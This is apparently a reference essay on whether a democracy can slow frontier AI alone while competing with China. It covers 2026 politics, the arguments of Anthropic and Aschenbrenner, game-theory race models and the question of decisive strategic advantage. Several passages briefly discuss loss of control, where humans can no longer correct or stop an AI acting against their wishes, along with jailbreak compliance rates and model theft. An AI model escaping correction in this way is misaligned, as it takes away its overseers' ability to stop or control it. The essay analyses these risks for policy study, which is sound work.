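# Unilateral restraint and competition in AI: national security and the future of democratic institutions

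## The argument against slowing down alone

Unilateral restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) means slowing, limiting or forgoing an AI capability without any promise that rivals will do the same. Many officials and company leaders hold that a democracy cannot safely do this, because an authoritarian rival, in practice China, would take the lead. The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, which means the most capable models at a given time and the work of building their successors. That work takes enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. American firms design the best of these chips. Since 2022 the US government has tried to keep them from China through export controls, which legally limit foreign sales of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

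Governments treat AI as a source of military and economic power. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law, reports that the US Commerce Department cited faster military decisions, better design of weapons, including nuclear weapons, and the surveillance of citizens when it wrote the 2022 export controls. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 said that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and reap "broad economic and security benefits".

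The argument moved to the centre of American politics in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted "some guardrails" but called the loss of America's edge a national security threat. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted Congress to act so that development could slow. Two days later Johnson said that any moratorium would cost the country its edge over China, according to Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) in the Chinese state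 newspaper Global Times.

Trump then told the United Nations that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" and that he would encourage it rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). When the White House posted *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) in November, its website menu listed "Lead the World in SI" first among the top priorities.

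### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI will shift the balance of power between states.
2. An authoritarian state is close behind the leading democracy.
3. That state would not match the democracy's restraint.
4. A lead for that state would be worse than the risks of going fast.
5. Therefore a democracy must not hold back alone.

Different evidence bears on each step of the argument. To judge how far AI shifts power, analysts study what a winner could do strategically with a lead. They can measure how close China is in months of model capability or as a ratio of compute. Evidence on whether Beijing would match restraint comes from formal models of races, past cases of one-sided restraint, simulation exercises, and the conduct of companies and both governments in 2026. The comparison of harms is the hardest step to test. It draws on strategic analysis and on research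 into why democracies prevailed and how a race affects their checks on power.

The conclusion does not quite follow as stated. It holds only if "close behind" means close enough that the proposed slowdown would give the rival the lead. A six-week delay does little harm when the rival is six months behind, but a ten-year ban would probably forfeit the whole lead. Anyone making the argument therefore has to specify how long the lead is relative to the slowdown, which short versions leave out.

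The argument also does not assume that going fast is safe. Someone can believe there is a serious chance of loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes, and still favour racing because they think the rival would be less careful about the same danger.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the argument. Anthropic has a stake in it, since the company sells frontier models and the policies it asks for would hamper its Chinese competitors, but the paper makes a detailed case.

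The paper's main example on power is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Anthropic expects such new abilities to reach the field in "weeks, not years", and it notes that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also expects a lead in AI to spread to semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, because good models speed up research there.

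Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of China's and that the American lead in compute is much larger. It attributes the narrower lead in models to two workarounds. Chinese labs get American chips through smugglers or rent them in data centres abroad, where the export rules do not apply. They also use thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply.

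The two scenarios differ in how Washington responds. In the first, it closes the workarounds, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Democracies use the time to set rules for the technology, and Beijing has reason to bargain. In the second, Washington does nothing or loosens the controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months, the Chinese state puts them to use faster than its rivals do, and cheap Chinese systems on Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries.

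Anthropic argues that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous because powerful AI may remove a limit on autocrats, who have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression. The paper cites Xinjiang, where state agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitored communications on a scale that human officers alone could not manage.

Anthropic also argues that a close race is dangerous because companies under pressure skip tests before release, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It doubts that Chinese labs would do the safety work that others skip. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation by 2025, and a US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, against 8% for American reference models. These figures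 concern safeguards against misuse, so they are weak evidence for the premise that Beijing would not match a slowdown. The paper describes a Communist Party eager to lead and says talks will go best when America is far ahead, but it never examines how China would respond to an American pause.

The paper argues for a larger lead, not against slowing as such. It objects to the word "race" because that suggests a finish line, and it describes a lasting contest over models, adoption at home, sales abroad and political resilience. Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive was asking the industry to slow. The two positions are compatible if a country can use some of its lead to slow down.

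### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the same argument two years earlier, and more starkly than Anthropic, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. His case depends on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Aschenbrenner reasoned that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overpower every rival.

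He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 deaths, compared with at least 20,000 among the Iraqis. He thought the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and tiny drones could sabotage launchers. If AI improved itself fast enough, a lead of months might suffice.

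In this account, China could catch up by building more power stations than America and stealing the algorithms. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlights, among other claims, a forecast that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

Aschenbrenner also argued directly that China could never match restraint, a premise that Anthropic barely supports. He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each would be tempted to break out of any agreement, and would expect the other to do the same. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on the claim that a few months' lead would be decisive. Someone who rejects that claim has much less reason to think that China could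 never match restraint, because cheating would gain much less and a treaty would be easier to keep.

Instead, he wanted an alliance of democracies to have a "healthy lead", say two years rather than two months. The leader could use part of that lead to slow down, for example by delaying six months at a critical moment to make sure its systems were safe, and could offer China a deal once the outcome was clear. So even this famous case for racing includes a slowdown. The essay's forecasts have a mixed record. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review on a personal blog, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that export controls turned out looser than he expected.

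### How the race became policy

Washington was using this language well before 2024. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, 2026) dates American fear of Chinese AI to 2017, when China's State Council set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, reported that "we must win the AI competition" (The Washington Times, 2021). But the commission also said America could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology (Klein, South China Morning Post).

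The chip controls of 7 October 2022 turned the language into law. They barred designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this a landmark in relations between the two countries. Some weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained that America used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead but now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". China called the controls "technological bullying" and challenged them at the World Trade Organization.

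The Trump administration kept the framing and changed the policy. Its Action Plan treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security, according to *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025), a summary on the legal site Lawfare. In the foreword, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump asked for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But Transformer shows that his administration defined victory differently from Biden's. Biden's officials feared that China would be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, so they withheld chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, held that America wins if the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips. The same premise can therefore support opposite policies on chips, the main instrument of the competition, so it does not settle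 much by itself.

Critics say that industry promoted the race because the race paid. Transformer has the most evidence:

- In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would put America behind China.
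- In 2024, a campaign website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for said a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

The article adds that China's main AI strategy focuses on using AI across industry and never mentions AGI. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* both warn that talk of a race is self-fulfilling, because Beijing hears it too. *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that in 2017 Amodei himself said a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

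The usual reply is that the race is real no matter who profits from it. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or its importance, though the first observer it quoted was from an investment firm. Both Transformer and Werner concede that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. Industry was also divided, with Nvidia calling the chip controls "misguided" and Anthropic wanting them tighter.

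The events of September 2026 also fit the charge badly, because the heads of the leading labs were asking to slow down and the White House refused. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies called this request self-serving too, and the Chinese experts in Qi's report saw both American camps as trying to contain China. Because anyone's motives can be questioned here, suspicion is a reason to check the premises against evidence that the companies did not supply.

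### Who slows, how much, and what

The argument hits some kinds of restraint much harder than others, and people on both sides blur them.

When a single company pauses, its domestic competitors carry on, so the country's lead shrinks at most to that of its next-best lab. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause, in which one lab stops capability research, moves its staff to products and to alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend), and resumes training if nobody follows. Irving was responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against pausing alone, and complained that Alexander had picked the weakest version to criticize. But Irving also considers a conditional pause difficult, because a company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

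When a country slows AI development by law or by an agreement among its companies, the limits apply to all its labs but not to China's. The argument is about this case, which includes the coordinated slowdown that Trump rejected. A group of democracies that includes the Netherlands and Japan can slow its own labs while still withholding chipmaking equipment from China. Dutch and Japanese firms, as well as American ones, make the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the 2022 controls depended on the Dutch and Japanese governments joining. A joint slowdown is still unilateral restraint with respect to China, but it puts the democracies at much less of a disadvantage.

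Slowing down can mean stopping or pacing. Stopping means training no new frontier models. Pacing means running frontier research below its maximum speed while still developing and deploying AI, for instance by capping the compute that labs spend on research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, takes the safety case for pacing as given and argues that America can pace without losing its lead, because its real advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, not the few months it has in research. If that is right, one can accept every numbered premise and still support pacing. The same reasoning does not justify a full stop of unlimited length, because a compute lead that nobody uses for training erodes as the rival builds its own compute.

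Limits on building AI also differ from limits on using it. A ban on police use of facial recognition does not prevent anyone from training the next model, so Zuckerberg's warning applied an argument about frontier development to limits on use. Still, limits on use can also put a country at a disadvantage. Anthropic thinks a country with slightly weaker models could still gain an advantage by adopting them faster, and a democracy that unilaterally kept AI out of its armed forces might be worse off even if it led in research.

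### The second claim

A separate worry concerns democratic dominance. Democracies together now hold most of the world's wealth, military power and leading technology, but this is a recent development. Authoritarianism, mostly in the form of monarchy, is "by far the most common political system in history", as Aschenbrenner observes. Scholars disagree about why democracies became dominant, but if part of the reason is that modern states needed willing soldiers and skilled workers, then machines that can replace both would remove that advantage. Democracies might then lose their dominance, or keep it but lose their own checks on power.

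On its face, this strengthens the case for racing, since a fragile position is worth defending. But the power a democracy would gain by winning could still be dangerous in its own hands. Aschenbrenner describes robotic police and soldiers that obey one leader perfectly, so that the leader need never fear a coup or a revolt. He has dictators in mind, but an elected president with such a force would also need fewer people's consent.

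Racing to stay ahead in AI may itself endanger democratic institutions. Aschenbrenner wanted the labs locked down, and according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* he proposed that the government take over the leading ones. The Cairo Review warns that companies and the state are moving towards closed development, with the strongest systems hidden from the public and from allies. Companies have already cited the race to oppose laws that would bind them. If this haste weakens legislatures, courts and public scrutiny, a democracy could win the race and still lose part of the system it was trying to protect. Anyone who considers a Chinese lead worse than the risks of speed has to count that loss among those risks.

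Those racing to develop AI can argue that it will strain democratic institutions at any speed. If so, slowing down alone gives up the lead without protecting those institutions. Anthropic's paper lists political resilience as one of its four fronts but then sets it aside, so it does not help to decide whether the pace of development affects the strain.

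## Game-theory models of a race

The premise that a rival would not match restraint usually rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. In the standard story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed. In the AI version, each country gains by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

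Some numbers make this concrete. Each cell gives the country's own payoff first and its rival's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If its rival holds back, a country gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If its rival races, the country gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both countries race and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back.

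Lower the payoffs wherever somebody races, and the result is a trust game, also known as a stag hunt or coordination game.

| Trust game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the rival races, the country still prefers to race, by 3 to 1. But if the rival holds back, the country now prefers to hold back too, by 6 to 5. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both sides hold back and one where both race. In either, neither side can do better by changing course alone.

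This changes the case for unilateral restraint. Suppose a country stops first and its rival can see this. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival keeps going and gets 7, while the country gets 3. In the trust game, the rival does better by stopping too. If the country in that game cannot see what its rival is doing, then with these numbers it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

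In both games, a country does worst when it holds back and its rival races, so neither game supports restraint against a rival that will race no matter what. The trust game supports restraint as an opening move, which the country would reverse if the rival did not hold back too.

### What decides which game it is

Both tables above follow a formula from the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development of AGI. The first to build it gets A, and the other gets B. A country that develops at normal speed while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c to reflect the added risk of disaster. Both tables set A at 10, B at 2 and x at one quarter. They differ only in c, which is 1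 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 in the trust game.

The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(½ − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust game when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone: the extra chance of being first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. Here that comes to 2. So it isn't enough to show that AI is a contest with a valuable prize. Someone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma is also claiming that the prize, discounted by how much racing improves the odds, outweighs the shared danger.

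*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, expresses the same idea as a probability. In its model, the race becomes a trust game once the chance that racing ends in doom exceeds a threshold, which is the value of winning divided by the sum of the value of winning and the badness of doom. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued that the race is a trust problem.

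*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* reaches the opposite answer by defining security as a country's own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a country that pauses alone automatically loses security. The rationale is that defeat is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a later one. But the formula has no term for disaster, so it was almost bound to produce a prisoner's dilemma.

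Both games assume that the two sides would rather hold back together than race together. A government that sees large benefits and little danger would rather have both race, a case that game theorists call deadlock and the usual debate skips. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* have this form in any single round, where two unsafe players get 2 points each and two safe players get 1. But the risk of disaster accumulates over the race. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 points times the chance of avoiding disaster. Joint safety is therefore better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. President Trump's plan to encourage AI rather than rein it in may fit deadlock better than a prisoner's dilemma. A government in deadlock would turn down even a treaty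 that China was certain to keep.

The RAND model assumes that the whole cost c falls on both countries as soon as one of them accelerates. A country facing a racing rival can therefore never benefit from holding back, because doing so lowers its chance of being first without reducing anyone's risk. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limits. If a second racer added to the danger, holding back alone would be the better choice whenever the added danger lowered a country's payoff by more than 2 in the numbers above. The case for restraint against a determined racer depends on how much risk America's racing adds to the risk that China's racing already creates.

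### Cutting corners to win

A developer can give up some safety for speed without giving up all of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

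The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 2. At that value, the range of skill is twice the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

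Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The surprising result is that a team takes fewer risks when it does not know how capable it is, because it cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. When all teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a strong rival just behind it cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

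In that last case the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This supports Aschenbrenner's and Anthropic's wish for a large lead, since a leader further in front can take more care. But measures that widen the lead may also raise enmity, which would lower the safety level.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which a lead raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead raises that chance. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can greatly improve its odds by sacrificing a little safety.

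Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer when they know about each other. Knowledge has two effects:

- States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one sees that gambling will not help.
- States that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead.

At moderate decisiveness the calming effect is stronger, and public knowledge is safer than each side knowing only about itself. Public knowledge becomes the less safe of the two at high decisiveness. In the paper's main illustration, this change happens at a decisiveness of 6, where a state with a net lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

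The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force believed its country was far behind, so America built quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Public information can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed everyone that the race was close and pushed Washington to hurry its own satellite. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the mechanism, so the cases don't test it.

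In the paper's model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocratic rival such as China than against another democracy if autocracies mind disasters less. The paper infers that they do from research on wartime casualties. Both sides also take less care if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, because each side's caution then gives less protection. This matters in a race with China because a Chinese lab that came second would probably keep working.

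### A model in which pausing alone can pay

In the models of safety levels above, a disaster is never worse than a rival's complete victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped that limit and asked when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. Their model has five quantities:

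- Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the follower. It combines compute, research progress and wealth, and is 0 at parity.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W.
- C is the cost of losing control, which falls on both sides. Both get −C if it happens.
- σ is uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a capability gap settles who wins.
- s is the safety level. A side that pauses has a level of 1, and a side that races has 0.85, which means a 15% chance that its victory ends in catastrophe.

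If both sides make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A side that races against a pausing rival gets a boost B = (1 − s)/σ, which multiplies its odds of winning by e^B. Each side prefers to pause when C is above the level at which racing and pausing have equal expected value.

If W = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and σ = 0.2 and s = 0.85, then B is 0.75, and racing against a pausing rival roughly doubles a side's odds. At a gap of 0.2, the leader would win an even race 73% of the time.

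| Who pauses, and when | Pauses if C exceeds | Gap of 0.2 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
| Leader, if the follower races | [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 | 0.70 | 2.16 |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1 | 1.57 | 0.76 |
| Follower, if the leader races | [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1 | 3.63 | 2.16 |

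The figure of 0.70 is easy to check by hand. If both sides race at a gap of 0.2, the leader has a 62% chance of winning safely, and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If the leader pauses while the follower races, those figures fall to 56% and 6.6%. Pausing therefore lowers the leader's chance of victory by about 6 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by about 8, which is better for the leader if the difference in value between defeat and catastrophe is at least 0.70 times the difference between victory and defeat.

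The follower faces a worse trade-off than the leader. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of a safe win rises from 27% to 37%, but it creates a 6.6% risk of catastrophe. It will match the leader's pause only if C is above 1.57.

Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "worlds", and three of them appear at this gap as C rises:

- Below 0.70 both sides race. The paper calls this world Preemption.
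- Between 0.70 and 1.57 the leader pauses and the follower races on. This is Subversion.
- Above 1.57 the follower matches the leader's pause, and mutual pausing is the only stable outcome. This is Safe Harmony.

The fourth world, Trust, appears when the sides are close. At parity, with C between 0.76 and 2.16, each side will pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Both games from the start of this section can occur at parity. When C is 0.5, a side gets 0.53 by racing against a pausing rival and 0.50 from a mutual pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 1, racing against a pausing rival yields only 0.48, so the game is a trust game.

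With these settings, the race is a trust game only if the gap is below about 0.12, meaning the leader would win an even race less than 64% of the time. A larger lead makes it easier for the leader to pause alone but makes the follower less willing to join. This complicates the hope that China will bargain once America is far ahead, at least if the follower expects to gain nothing by losing safely.

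In Subversion, the follower exploits the leader's restraint, as opponents of slowing down predict, but the leader still does better by pausing. With C at 1, its expected payoff is 0.50 if it pauses while the follower races and 0.47 if it races too. Even if China would take advantage of an American pause, therefore, the pause would not necessarily be a mistake.

Other work gives mixed results on whether followers take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that a follower does not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. However, the main finding of the experiment on an idealised AI race is that falling behind drives unsafe development.

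### How much the result can bear

The model's most important weakness is how it defines "pause". A side that pauses keeps developing AI with maximum safety and can still win. At a gap of 0.2 it beats a racing follower 56% of the time, and at parity it beats a racing rival 32% of the time. This is slow, careful development, closer to pacing than to the moratorium the paper is meant to analyze. If a paused side could not win, pausing against a racing rival would not be the better choice at any value of C, because the pauser would give up every chance of victory and face the rival's full risk. The LessWrong post does treat a pause as not building the technology, and in its model holding back alone is the better choice only if doom is certain.

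Another weakness is that the model uses the same quantity, 1 − s, for the risk a racer takes and the speed it gains. A racer that takes only a little risk therefore gains only a little speed. But a country might gain a lot of speed by building more data centres, at little extra risk per model. The last row of the next table keeps the original speed boost but cuts the risk of racing from 15% to 5%. All rows use a gap of 0.2.

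| Change to the example | Leader pauses against a racing follower if C exceeds | Follower matches a pause if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| Less uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.35 | 3.56 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.5) | No minimum | 0.29 |
| Same speed boost, 5% risk | 4.71 | 6.71 |

Each change alters the result substantially. Halving the winner's advantage makes the leader pause however harmful a catastrophe would be, whereas separating speed from risk raises the leader's threshold for pausing nearly sevenfold. The paper also describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but σ measures how much luck decides the contest, because the formula always produces a winner. The model would need another outcome to represent a world where nobody can build superintelligence.

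The two camps' basic disagreement is over the values of C and W. The model shows that they should be debating these values, but it cannot settle which are right. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of months to be decisive, which puts W near 1. If he also thought Chinese domination about as bad as losing control of AI, C would be near 0 and America's best choice in the model would be to race. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than living under a foreign power would choose a C well above 4, and both sides would then pause regardless of what the other did.

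The model also gives both countries the same C, the perceived cost of losing control. If Beijing fears losing control less than Washington does, an American pause could lead to Subversion even though Americans thought the danger was high enough for Safe Harmony. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes. Nearly all of that evidence comes from outside China, so it is a weak guide to how the follower perceives the cost.

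### Races that unfold over time

In most of these models, each side chooses once. Real governments can watch each other and change course, which ought to help cooperation. Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Both countries develop at normal speed until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. This threat can deter acceleration if AGI is probably still far off and normal development is better for both countries in the meantime than a mutual race. The threat weakens as AGI's expected arrival gets closer, because fewer rounds are likely to remain in which to punish a country for accelerating.

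Repeating the game does not always encourage cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which America and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both sides.

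In a more detailed model, the leader can serve its own interest by pausing while its rival races. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading AI model gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper studies. If it is high, pacing is the only one, and in between either can happen. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then waits until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may extend to the United States and China, but the firms in the model care only about profit, so it leaves out a country's fear of conquest.

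Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge raises the risk, but teams in their model choose only once and can use what they know only to decide how many corners to cut. Firms that move repeatedly can also use it to respond to a rival that stops cooperating.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) contains the model closest to the American situation. A leader is six months ahead in capability, and the follower makes 81% of its early progress by absorbing the leader's advances. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less to absorb, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan derives the 81% from them. The mechanism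 is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and spends them on safety research, and to 27% if both countries pause for that long. The leader can therefore get nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause by pausing alone. If it paused alone for more than a year, the follower would overtake it, so longer pauses have to be mutual.

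These figures depend on the danger ending for everyone when the first country reaches the final level of AI. If the follower's own development remains dangerous after that, much of the gain can vanish. A 24-month mutual pause reduces the risk to 7% under the first assumption but leaves it at 79% under the second.

Slowing down without stopping can also reduce the risk. A leader at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5% into safety. If it instead puts 5% into capability research and 25% into safety throughout, the risk falls from 80% to 41%, even with the follower racing. But a rule that slows the leader only when its models become dangerous raises the risk to 97%. Such a rule can make the leader's own development safer, but it lets the follower catch up just when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

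Gan also works out when two countries in a prisoner's dilemma could keep an agreed pause. At the start, inspections need only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time to deter it, because a country that gets caught ends up back in the race. As both sides' compute grows, however, a country that cheated could catch up faster, and in the main example the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. When only the leader halts, a follower six months behind would catch up in 12 months, or in 4.4 if it had as much compute as the leader.

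## Strategic analysis of what winning would bring

Formal models of a race take the value of winning as given, and their results depend heavily on it. In Roussel and colleagues' example, halving the winner's advantage was enough for the leader to pause even if its rival kept racing. Whether a democracy can safely hold back therefore depends partly on what the winner would gain.

Many advocates of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their critical infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that ability too. For a country with nuclear weapons, the claim that coming second means ruin therefore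 holds only if the winner gains a strategic monopoly.

### From better models to domination

A country with the best AI models reaches a strategic monopoly only if all of the following happen:

1. Its models pull far ahead of its rivals' models.
2. Its rivals fail to copy, steal or rebuild those models in time.
3. Its factories and armed forces turn the models' ideas into large numbers of working weapons.
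4. Those weapons protect it from nuclear retaliation.
5. Its rivals do not wreck the project first.
6. It keeps control of its own AI.

If each of the six steps had a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all of them would succeed about 12% of the time. The 70% is only for illustration. Someone who expects an extreme jump in AI ability would give most of the steps much higher odds, because the same jump would help with several of them.

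The usual reason to expect a big lead is that AI may automate AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A country that reached this point six months before its rival would be five years of ordinary progress ahead when the rival got there. But the rival could then go through the same stages just as quickly, so the leader would have about six months to make its advantage permanent.

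The rival might also catch up sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that advancing the frontier may get harder with each step, while a follower can distil the leader's models. The follower can also steal them. On a widely used five-level scale of AI security, only the top level stops the best-resourced state hackers, and in 2025 most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3. A thief still needs the compute and skill to run a stolen model and improve it, so theft helps a well-equipped rival such as China more than a poorly equipped one.

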